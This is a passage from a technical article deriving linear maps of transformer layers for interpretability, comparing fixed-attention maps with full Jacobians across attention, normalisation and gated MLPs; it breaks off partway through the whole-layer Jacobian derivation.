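# Linearising transformer layers for interpretability: fixed attention weights and Jacobians

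## What a transformer layer computes and what it means to make it linear

Linearising a layer of a language model means replacing it with a linear map (in practice, a matrix) computed at one particular input. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one internal design. Each layer is a nonlinear function, so doubling the input does not double the output, and the effect of making two changes together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal values, how it arrives at an output. This is much easier for a matrix, so researchers often explain the matrix and offer the result as an explanation of the layer. That explanation is sound to the extent that the matrix behaves like the layer, and different ways of constructing the matrix match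 the layer in different respects.

### The parts of a layer

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("Colosseum" is four tokens in one Llama model, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026).) The model maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers, and every layer then adds to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream at that position. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer, a column vector, and $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for all positions together.

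A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the arrangement that Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call standard, a normalisation step $N$ precedes each of them:

$$u_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^h, \qquad y_i = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(N(u_i)).$$

The vector $y_i$ is the layer's output and the next layer's input, and $F$ stands for the whole function from $X$ to $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. The normalisation in most recent models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

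$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{k} x_k^2}.$$

The vector $\gamma$ holds learned scale factors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and adds a learned offset.

The terms $o_i^h$ come from $H$ attention heads, the only parts of the layer that move information between positions. With $\hat x_i = N(x_i)$, head $h$ forms a query, a key and a value at every position by multiplying with three learned matrices:

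$$q_i^h = W_Q^h \hat x_i, \qquad k_j^h = W_K^h \hat x_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_V^h \hat x_j.$$

The score $s_{ij}^h = (q_i^h)^\top k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, measures how well the query at the receiving position $i$ matches the key at the source position $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

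$$a_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}^h)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im}^h)}, \qquad j \le i.$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a position takes information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

$$o_i^h = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h v_j^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, \hat x_j, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h.$$

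Code usually concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to each head adding its own term. They also pointed out that, in the last formula, the weights $a_{ij}^h$ determine which positions the head takes from, while the matrix $W_{OV}^h$ determines what it moves. An input can therefore affect a head's output through the content that the head moves, with the attention weights unchanged (the value path), or by changing the attention weights (the query-key path).

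Current models add refinements. For example, OPEN-1B rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, normalises them a second time, has 16 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values, and in most layers restricts attention to a window of 512 tokens. These refinements don't change the form of the head's output. Except for the sharing of value matrices, they affect only the weights $a_{ij}^h$.

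The MLP works on each position separately. In Llama-style models, such as those in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), it has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} z) \odot W_{\text{up}} z\big], \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = t\,\sigma(t),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid. The first factor acts as a gate on the second, since it scales each entry of $W_{\text{up}} z$ up or down. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced this variant, SwiGLU, after finding that it predicted missing text better than an ungated layer of the same size, and offered no explanation of why.

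### Where linearity fails

Normalisation is the clearest case of nonlinearity. The denominator $r(x)$ depends on $x$, so doubling $x$ leaves $N(x)$ unchanged, whereas a linear map would double it. LayerNorm is nonlinear for the same reason. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the usual remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant, which reduces LayerNorm to multiplication by a matrix plus an offset.

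The softmax in an attention head is nonlinear, but the head would be nonlinear even without it. Each score is a product of two vectors that depend on the input, and the head multiplies the attention weights by values that also depend on the input. Its output would therefore be cubic in $X$ without softmax or normalisation.

The MLP applies an activation function, SiLU, and also multiplies two input-dependent factors. Shazeer tested a "bilinear" version that removed the activation function and kept the product. Its held-out log-perplexity (an error measure, lower is better) was 1.648, compared with 1.677 for the ungated ReLU layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Products alone evidently supply much of the useful nonlinearity, and a linearisation has to handle them as well as curved functions such as SiLU.

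### Linear, affine, and linear at one input

A map $f$ is linear if $f(\alpha x + \beta y) = \alpha f(x) + \beta f(y)$ for all vectors $x, y$ and numbers $\alpha, \beta$. Such a map is multiplication by a matrix, and it sends zero to zero. An affine map adds a constant offset, $f(x) = Ax + b$. Every part of a linear map's output can be traced to some part of the input, but the offset $b$ comes from no input, so anyone dividing up the output must decide how to treat it. Offsets can come from bias terms, which OPEN-1B and many other recent models leave out. Elhage and colleagues observe that when a model has bias terms, one can fold them into the weights by giving the input an extra entry that always equals 1.

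Multiplication by $W_{OV}^h$ is linear for every text, but no single matrix describes the whole layer for every text, so a linear description of the layer starts from a reference input $X^*$, meaning a particular text and the internal values it produces. Engineers call this an operating point. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) takes the term from control theory, along with the practice of describing every other input by its deviation $\delta = x - x^*$. Starred symbols below, such as $a_{ij}^{h*}$, are values at the reference input.

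A nonlinear layer can easily be written in a form that looks linear. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) writes every component as $F(X) = A(X)\,X$, where the matrix $A(X)$ depends on the input. For an activation function $\phi$, it rewrites $\phi(z)$ as the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ times $z$. The equation holds at every input, but the matrix computed at $X^*$ need not give the correct output at any other input, and other matrices can also give the correct output at $X^*$. For a single nonzero vector $x^*$ with output $y^*$, the matrix $y^* x^{*\top} / (x^{*\top} x^*)$ also maps $x^*$ to $y^*$ exactly, although it maps every vector to a multiple of $y^*$ and contains nothing of the layer's structure. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their linearisations, including the ratio, for simplicity. Exact agreement at one input is therefore a weak test, and choosing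 a linear map requires some further criterion.

### What a matrix makes possible

Suppose that at some reference input the output at position $i$ equals $\sum_{j \le i} L_{ij}\, x_j^*$, with one $d \times d$ matrix $L_{ij}$ for each pair of positions. Each term is then the contribution of position $j$ to that output. An unembedding matrix turns the network's final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the map covers the network up to the unembedding, including any final normalisation, and $w$ is the unembedding vector of a candidate next token, then $w^\top L_{ij}\, x_j^*$ is position $j$'s share of that token's logit, called an attribution score.

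Linear layers also combine. If two successive layers act as $I + A_1$ and $I + A_2$, where the identity $I$ is the residual stream carried forward, then together they act as

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1.$$

Each term corresponds to a route through the network that bypasses both layers, passes through only one of them, or passes through both. Elhage and colleagues used this expansion to analyse small models that have attention but no MLPs. A product such as $A_2 A_1$ acts like an extra set of weights connecting two layers directly.

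Finally, one can decompose a matrix using the singular value decomposition, $L = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in the input. The matrix maps each of them to the matching column of $U$, a left singular vector, scaled by the matching singular value in $\Sigma$. This helps because the matrices are large. In Llama 3.2 3B, where $d = 3072$, a single $L_{ij}$ has about 9.4 million entries. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, linearised whole models on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" and found that a few singular values were much larger than the rest. The leading left singular vectors corresponded to plausible next tokens such as "most". The leading right singular vectors corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin", along with other tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt.

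*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, warns that these benefits do not follow from the residual stream being a sum of layer outputs, which makes it linear only in a trivial sense. The sum is not a linear function of anything useful, because adding a vector $v$ at one layer changes the output of every later layer, mainly because of the MLP activations and the normalisation. The note adds that even a network with no residual connections is linear in this trivial sense. This is correct, and it explains why a linear description of a layer has to name its reference input, since the architecture alone does not guarantee that the description holds at any other input.

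### Detaching, and the two families of map

Automatic differentiation, which deep learning software uses in training, computes both kinds of map. The software records each elementary operation as the network runs forward, then applies the chain rule through that record to find the derivative of any output with respect to any input. Detaching a quantity removes it from the record without changing its value. The network's output therefore stays the same, but the derivatives change because the chain rule treats the detached quantity as a constant.

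The SiLU function, $t\,\sigma(t)$, shows the effect on a single number. At $t = 2$ its value is 1.762 and its true slope is 1.091, which gives the tangent line $1.091t - 0.420$. Detaching the sigmoid factor makes the software return a slope of $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ instead, which gives the line $0.881t$.

| | SiLU | Tangent line | Line with sigmoid detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 2$ (reference) | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
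| $t = 2.1$ | 1.871 | 1.871 | 1.850 |
| $t = -2$ | −0.238 | −2.602 | −1.762 |

At the reference input, the detached line gives the right value without an offset but has the wrong slope, while the tangent has the right slope but needs an offset to give the right value. Both are inaccurate far from the reference input, and in this example the tangent's error is larger.

A fixed-attention map treats the attention weights $a_{ij}^{h*}$ as constants, and usually the normalisation denominators and gates too, just as detaching the sigmoid in SiLU treats the sigmoid as a constant. The map therefore keeps the value path and drops the query-key path. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives with nothing detached, so it includes both paths, but only to first order in the deviation $\delta$.

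The terminology in the literature does not always follow this distinction. Golden calls his fixed-attention map a "detached Jacobian". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces influences between internal features of a model, uses plain "Jacobian" for a matrix computed with normalisation, attention and MLP nonlinearities all held constant.

### Interventions, and what the evidence has to settle

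Researchers test whether a linear map describes the real network by changing something inside the network and comparing the results. In ablation, they overwrite a component's activation (the values it outputs) and measure how the model's output changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

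Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt. For example, a researcher saves the activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with and without one of those activations patched in, to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching picks out components that handle that difference, whereas ablating a component disturbs everything it carries.

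Both interventions are usually large changes from the reference input, and neither map is guaranteed to be accurate for large changes. The evidence therefore has to show how precisely each map reproduces the layer at the reference input, how fast its error grows with the deviation, and whether it still predicts the result of deleting a token or patching a component. It also has to show whether a map averaged over a few examples works on texts not used to compute it. For fixed-attention maps, it also has to show how much of a model's behaviour depends on the query-key path, since a map that takes the attention weights as given cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

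## Holding attention weights fixed: the derivation

The fixed-attention map began as a thought experiment in which we run a model twice. We record every head's attention weights on the first run, then overwrite the weights with the recorded ones on the second, whatever the input is. Elhage and colleagues called this freezing the attention patterns and applied it to attention-only models, ignoring biases and normalisation. The softmax is then the only source of nonlinearity, so freezing it makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The derivation below starts from that case and then adds back the MLPs, biases and normalisation.

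### One attention head

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the column of $nd$ entries formed by stacking the $n$ residual-stream vectors. Let $A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of a head's attention weights, with $a_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ and zeros wherever the causal mask applies. When $A$ is held constant, the head's three steps are all linear: multiplying by $W_V$, averaging with $A$, and multiplying by $W_O$.

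The value and output matrices act on features and leave positions alone, while $A$ does the opposite. The Kronecker product expresses both kinds of step in one notation: $P \otimes Q$ is the large matrix that has the block $p_{ij}Q$ wherever $P$ has the entry $p_{ij}$. Since $(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = PR \otimes QS$, the three steps collapse into one:

$$(I \otimes W_O)(A \otimes I)(I \otimes W_V) = A \otimes W_O W_V = A \otimes W_{OV}.$$

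Suppose there are two positions, and the second takes 30% of its weight from the first. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \otimes W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{OV} & 0 \\ 0.3\,W_{OV} & 0.7\,W_{OV} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every block is the same matrix times a number, so a head with constant weights reads the same features from every position, in different amounts. It also reads few features, because the rank of $W_{OV}$ is at most the dimension of the value vectors. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, that dimension was 64, while the residual stream had 768 dimensions.

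### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. A model with one attention layer is then a product of three factors, and multiplying out gives

$$(I \otimes W_U)\Big(I + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(I \otimes W_E) = I \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E.$$

Each term on the right is a path from input tokens to logits. The term $W_U W_E$ bypasses the heads, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one. In each of the other terms, the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ lists how attending to each source token would change the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched it for large entries and summarised it by its eigenvalues. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12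 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, meaning they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues regarded this test as good evidence of copying but not proof.

One of their examples shows what each of the two factors does. A head may attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", and so help to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ acts only on "keep", so its output does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". If the head makes both correct phrases more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

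With two attention layers, the expansion also contains products of a head $h_1$ in the first layer with a head $h_2$ in the second:

$$(A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2})(A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}) = A^{h_2}A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}.$$

The product has the same form as a single head, with its own attention pattern and value-output matrix, and Elhage and colleagues called it a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the total is $(1+H)^L$, so a large model has too many paths to list one by one.

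It is possible to measure them in groups, though. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention weights and then ran the model again with those weights forced, saving each head's output but adding zero to the residual stream in its place. The resulting loss reflects the direct path alone. On the next run they added the saved outputs, which brought in the single-head paths, and each further run allowed chains one head longer. In their two-layer model the virtual heads barely reduced the loss, although they suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. (They later found a bug that had hidden some of the interaction between heads in one diagram. It did not affect this test.)

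### Adding normalisation

RMSNorm divides $x_j$ by $r(x_j)$, and treating that denominator as the constant $r(x_j^*)$ leaves a diagonal matrix. Write $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of the learned scales $\gamma$, and $R$ for the diagonal matrix with entries $1/r(x_j^*)$, one per position. Normalisation of the whole sequence becomes $R \otimes \Gamma$, and a head preceded by it becomes

$$(A \otimes W_{OV})(R \otimes \Gamma) = AR \otimes W_{OV}\Gamma.$$

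The head is still a single Kronecker product. The effective weight on position $j$ is now $a_{ij}^*/r(x_j^*)$, and these weights no longer sum to one.

LayerNorm adds one more factor. Subtracting the mean is linear, since it is multiplication by $C = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Atad and colleagues therefore write LayerNorm at the reference input as $R \otimes \Gamma C$ plus the learned offset, with the standard deviations in $R$. Elhage and colleagues treat LayerNorm the same way, but point out that this makes the sizes of paths through different layers hard to compare. The scale factor commutes with everything else on a path, so it only reweights that path, but paths through different layers have different factors.

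They also suggested training models with batch normalisation, which uses statistics stored during training. These statistics stay constant when the trained model runs, so the diagonal matrix is correct for every input. The denominators of RMSNorm and LayerNorm change with the input, so a matrix built from their recorded values is correct only for inputs that produce those same values.

### Adding the MLP

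Elhage and colleagues could write the inputs to the MLP's activation function as a sum of paths, but they concluded that the activation, GELU, a smooth curve much like SiLU, prevented them from linearising any further. Later methods continue by splitting the activation into two factors and holding one constant.

For an ungated MLP, $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$, Atad and colleagues take the ratio of output to input at each hidden unit. With $z^* = W_1 x^*$, the MLP becomes the matrix

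$$M = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\phi(z^*)}{z^*}\right) W_1.$$

For SiLU the ratio is the sigmoid $\sigma(z^*)$, which is well defined even at zero. For ReLU the ratio is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. These are also the slopes, so the two families of linear map agree on ReLU units. For other activation functions, the ratio and slope can differ even in sign. At $z = -2$, SiLU has a ratio of 0.119 and a slope of −0.091. Shen and Li (2026) derive the slope version in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks*, a paper about training image classifiers. Their layer consists of a linear operator, a normalisation with constant statistics and an activation function. Its Jacobian contains the same kind of constant diagonal matrix for the normalisation, but has $\phi'(z^*)$ in place of the ratio.

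Holding the ratio fixed does not make a SwiGLU layer linear, because the activation's output is multiplied by a second factor that also depends on the input. If only the sigmoid is constant, each hidden unit computes $\sigma^* \cdot (w_{\text{gate}}^\top x)(w_{\text{up}}^\top x)$, which is quadratic in $x$. Here $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the unit's rows of the two weight matrices. Automatic differentiation produces one term for each of the two input-dependent factors, so multiplying the resulting matrix by $x^*$ gives exactly twice the correct output.

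Golden avoids the problem by detaching the entire Swish factor (Swish is another name for SiLU) and leaving $W_{\text{up}}$ live:

$$M = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x^*)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

He adapted the idea from image-denoising networks built from ReLUs and layers without biases, where multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives the output. Transformers lack that property, so his method detaches the terms that prevent it. In the normalisation, it computes the variance from a detached copy of the input but leaves the input in the numerator attached.

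| Component | Constant | Live |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | root mean square | input vector |
| LayerNorm | standard deviation | input minus its mean |
| Attention head | attention weights | values |
| Ungated MLP (Atad and colleagues) | $\phi(z)/z$ | $z = W_1 x$ |
| SwiGLU MLP (Golden) | $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)$ | $W_{\text{up}}x$ |

### A whole layer, and a stack of layers

Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so its matrix is the identity plus the matrix of the sublayer. Write $G_j = \Gamma_1/r(x_j^*)$ for the normalisation before attention at position $j$, $G_i' = \Gamma_2/r(u_i^*)$ for the one before the MLP, and $M_i$ for the MLP's matrix at position $i$, computed from its own normalised input there. The block of the layer's matrix that carries position $j$ to position $i$ is

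$$L_{ij} = (I + M_i G_i')\Big(\delta_{ij} I + \sum_h a_{ij}^{h*}\, W_{OV}^h\, G_j\Big), \qquad j \le i,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The causal mask makes all blocks with $j > i$ zero. Older models such as BERT normalise after each addition instead of before each sublayer. Atad and colleagues give both versions, which contain the same factors in a different order.

The MLP's gates take different values at different positions, so $M_i$ differs from one position to the next, and the layer's matrix is no longer a single Kronecker product of one matrix over positions and one over features. Atad and colleagues therefore describe the operator with a four-index tensor (output position, output feature, input position, input feature). Elhage and colleagues had already used such tensors for attention-only models, and Atad and colleagues extend them to models with normalisation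 and MLPs.

A stack of layers is the product of their matrices, $L = L^{(N)} \cdots L^{(2)} L^{(1)}$. The size of $L$ is a practical obstacle, since it has about 604 million entries for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. Atad and colleagues usually need only the rows for one output position, which they obtain by substituting the recorded constants into the model and differentiating it automatically. The substituted model is linear, so its Jacobian is its matrix. Golden's detached Jacobian is the same kind of object, computed with a different implementation. One can also compute the matrix column by column by feeding in unit vectors, which saves memory but takes $nd$ forward passes.

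### What biases do

Bias terms make the linear map affine, and they behave differently in the two sublayers. In attention, query and key biases affect only the attention weights, which are held constant here. A value bias $b_V$ contributes $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} b_V = W_O b_V$ to the output, because the attention weights sum to one. The value and output biases together therefore add the same vector for every text.

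An MLP bias has no such invariance. If the ungated MLP computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, its offset at the reference input is

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\phi(z^*)}{z^*}\right) b_1 + b_2, \qquad z^* = W_1 x^* + b_1,$$

which changes with the reference input because the ratios do. Every later layer then multiplies the offset by its own matrix and adds another, so a deep model with biases ends up with $\mathbf{y}^* = L\mathbf{x}^* + b^*$, where $b^*$ mixes biases from the whole network and belongs to one text.

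The attribution scores of the input positions then sum to the logit minus the offset's contribution. Atad and colleagues dropped the offset when they ranked tokens by importance, but kept it when they used an averaged map to predict outputs on other examples, where they found it necessary for accuracy. Golden's method relies on linear layers without biases.

### Exact at the reference input, by construction

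The map reproduces the layer's output at $X^*$, and the proof follows the forward pass. When the input is $X^*$, each constant denominator equals the true one, so the normalised vectors and the values are correct. The constant attention weights are the ones the layer would have computed, so each head's output is correct, and so is each $u_i^*$. The MLP therefore receives its true input, where its constant factor also has the true value. The next layer then starts from a correct residual stream, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the last.

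This argument holds even if the transformer is randomly initialised and the text is nonsense. Agreement at $X^*$, which Golden found to within rounding error, therefore confirms that the code has detached the right quantities, but it can't confirm that the matrix explains the model.

For a single head, the map gives the exact new output after any change to the input, however large, that leaves the attention weights and normalisation denominators unchanged. The same is true of a full layer if the MLP gates also stay unchanged.

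### Other maps that are just as exact

Exactness at one input is a weak test. In Llama 3.2 3B, the part of the map that produces one output position from eight input tokens has 75,497,472 entries, and reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them. Adding any matrix that sends $\mathbf{x}^*$ to zero gives another map that is exact at $\mathbf{x}^*$.

Most of those alternatives are arbitrary, but some are as well justified as the published maps. For example, a hidden unit of a gated MLP might compute $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_1)\,z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are separate input features. At the reference input $(2, 3)$, its output is 5.285. Golden's rule treats the SiLU factor as constant and gives $1.762\,z_2$. Holding $z_2$ and the sigmoid constant instead gives $2.642\,z_1$.

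| $(z_1, z_2)$ | True output | SiLU factor constant | $z_2$ and sigmoid constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 3)$, reference | 5.285 | 5.285 | 5.285 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 5.285 |
| $(0, 3)$ | 0 | 5.285 | 0 |
| $(4, 3)$ | 11.784 | 5.285 | 10.570 |

The first map attributes the whole output to $z_2$, and the second attributes it all to $z_1$. Deleting either feature would reduce the output to zero, so each map predicts one deletion correctly and wrongly predicts that the other would change nothing. Any weighted average of the two maps is also exact, including the one that splits the output equally. Because the choice arises separately at every hidden unit, a model with $m$ gated units has $2^m$ exact maps from this source alone, before any averaging, and they may attribute the output to different inputs.

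Even the decision to hold attention weights constant and let values vary doesn't follow from exactness. Atad and colleagues' ratio trick works on attention scores too. Hold the values and the query constant and write each weight as $(a_{ij}^*/s_{ij}^*)\,s_{ij}$, where the score $s_{ij}$ is linear in the normalised vector at position $j$. With the denominators constant as before, the head's output becomes

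$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}^*}{s_{ij}^*}\, W_O v_j^* \cdot \frac{(q_i^*)^\top W_K\, \hat x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

This map is exact at the reference input as long as no score is zero, and it acts on the input only through the keys. It is a poor map because it depends on a quantity that has no effect on the model. Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged but alters every ratio $a_{ij}^*/s_{ij}^*$, and so changes the matrix. The value path has no comparable defect, since a head is linear in its values once the attention weights are given, and this is a good reason to prefer the fixed-attention map for heads. For the gated MLP, the only such reason to choose Golden's rule over the alternative is that one factor is linear and the other is curved.

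### What the constants leave unexplained

A fixed-attention map treats the attention weights as constants. It shows what a head moved and how much, but it gives no attribution to an input that affected the output only by attracting attention. The same applies to an input that only opened an MLP gate, such as $z_1$ under Golden's rule.

Holding attention weights fixed can omit an essential part of a mechanism, as Elhage and colleagues' induction heads show. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. In their two-layer models, this depends on a first-layer head that writes information about each token into the position after it. The induction head's keys include that information, and the match between keys and query determines where the head attends. With attention weights held constant, the path expansion includes all of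 the copying but omits the first-layer head's contribution to the keys, without which the induction head could not attend to the right position.

Explaining the attention weights takes a separate calculation. Elhage and colleagues also expand the attention scores into paths, each of which combines one route into the query with one into the key. The scores depend on products of two inputs, so they are bilinear and cannot be included in a single matrix from input to output. Later circuit studies had to add their own methods for attributing scores. The query and key matrices affect the fixed-attention map only through the recorded weights. Two models that differ only in those matrices but produce the same attention weights on a text therefore have identical fixed-attention maps for it, even if their heads attend to the same tokens for unrelated reasons.

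## Taking the Jacobian: the derivation

Differentiating the layer brings the query and key matrices back into its linear description. Below, we evaluate every quantity at the reference input, so we omit the stars. We write $d$ for a small change.

### The softmax

Take one row of attention weights, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, computed from scores $s$. All the weights share a denominator, so a change in one score affects every weight:

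$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_m} = a_j(\delta_{jm} - a_m), \qquad \text{or as a matrix,} \quad \mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the score changes gives $da_j = a_j\big(ds_j - \sum_m a_m\, ds_m\big)$. A weight therefore grows only if its score change exceeds the weighted average change. The matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) includes a proof that softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz, which means the change in the weights is at most half as long as the change in the scores.

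### One attention head

Applying the product rule to $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_{OV}\hat x_j$ gives

$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_{OV}\, d\hat x_j + \sum_j da_{ij}\, W_{OV}\hat x_j.$$

In the first sum the attention weights are constant, so it is the value path, and its block $a_{im}W_{OV}$ for source position $m$ is exactly the fixed-attention map of the head. The other sum is the query-key path. Substituting the softmax derivative turns it into

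$$\sum_j a_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_m a_{im}\,ds_{im}\Big) W_{OV}\hat x_j = \mathrm{Cov}_{a_i}\big(W_{OV}\hat x,\; ds_i\big).$$

This is a covariance because the weights in a row are positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over source positions. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, noticed the same structure with one-dimensional inputs, where part of the derivative is a variance. They used it to prove that the derivative is unbounded if the inputs can be arbitrarily far apart.

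For example, suppose a head puts weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on two positions that would contribute 4 and 1, so its output is 1.9. If a change in the input raises the score of the first position by 0.1, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (4-1) \times 0.1 = 0.063$, and the output rises by 0.064. If both positions contributed 4, the output would stay at 4 however the attention weights changed.

To write the covariance as a matrix, let $B = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_h}$, so that $s_{ij} = \hat x_i^\top B\, \hat x_j$. A score changes when either its query or its key changes. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, work out both contributions. In the notation used here, the Jacobian block from position $m$ to the head's output at $i$ is

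$$H_{im} = \underbrace{a_{im}W_{OV}}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\delta_{im}\,W_{OV}\,\Sigma_i B^\top}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{a_{im}W_{OV}(\hat x_m - \mu_i)(B^\top \hat x_i)^\top}_{\text{key}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors $\hat x_j$ under the weights $a_{ij}$. The query term appears only for $m = i$ because position $i$ alone supplies the query. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) contains an equivalent formula for changing all positions at once. With rotary position encodings, $B$ depends on the distance between the two positions. That alters this factorised form but not the covariance formula above it.

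The query and key terms both depend on how the attended vectors differ from their mean. They vanish if those vectors are identical, and also if one position receives all the weight. Do and Thai bound the size of the query term by

$$\tfrac12\,\|W_{OV}\|\,\|B\|\,D^2\Big(1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2\Big),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two attended vectors. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the last factor is only 0.02. The Jacobian of a sharply focused head is therefore close to its fixed-attention map, even though a large change to a key could send the attention somewhere else entirely.

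When attention is more spread out, one of the two maps can shrink a small difference between two inputs while the other enlarges it. Do and Thai derive a test for directions that shrink under the value path alone but grow once the attention weights can respond, and they found such directions in pretrained transformers. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) made a coarser comparison in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They ranked the tokens of 85 documents by the attention they receive in Qwen2.5-0.5B, weighted by the size of the vectors moved, and again by the estimated size of the corresponding blocks of the full Jacobian. The average rank correlation was 0.635, so attention weights and values alone give a fair idea of which tokens have influence, though this comparison ignores the direction of the effect.

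### Normalisation, the MLP and the whole layer

The derivative of RMSNorm has an extra factor because the denominator responds to the input:

$$dN(x) = \frac{1}{r(x)}\,\Gamma\,(I - \pi)\,dx, \qquad \pi = \frac{x x^\top}{x^\top x}.$$

The matrix $\pi$ projects onto the direction of $x$, so the factor $I - \pi$ removes any change that only lengthens or shortens $x$. Treating the denominator as constant leaves this factor out. LayerNorm has the same factor, applied after subtracting the mean.

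For an ungated MLP, the Jacobian contains the slopes $\phi'(z)$ that Shen and Li derived. A SwiGLU layer needs the product rule as well. With $g = W_{\text{gate}}z$ and $p = W_{\text{up}}z$, its Jacobian is

$$D = W_{\text{down}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\big)W_{\text{up}} + \mathrm{diag}\big(p \odot \mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\big)W_{\text{gate}}\Big].$$

Golden's map keeps only the $W_{\text{up}}$ term, whereas the Jacobian also gives some credit to an input that only opens a gate.

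The block of the whole layer's Jacobian from position $j$ to position $i$ is then

$$J_{ij} = \big(I + D_i G_i'(I - \pi_i')\big)\Big(\delta_{ij}I + \sum_h H_{ij}^h\, G_j (I - \pi_j)\Big),$$

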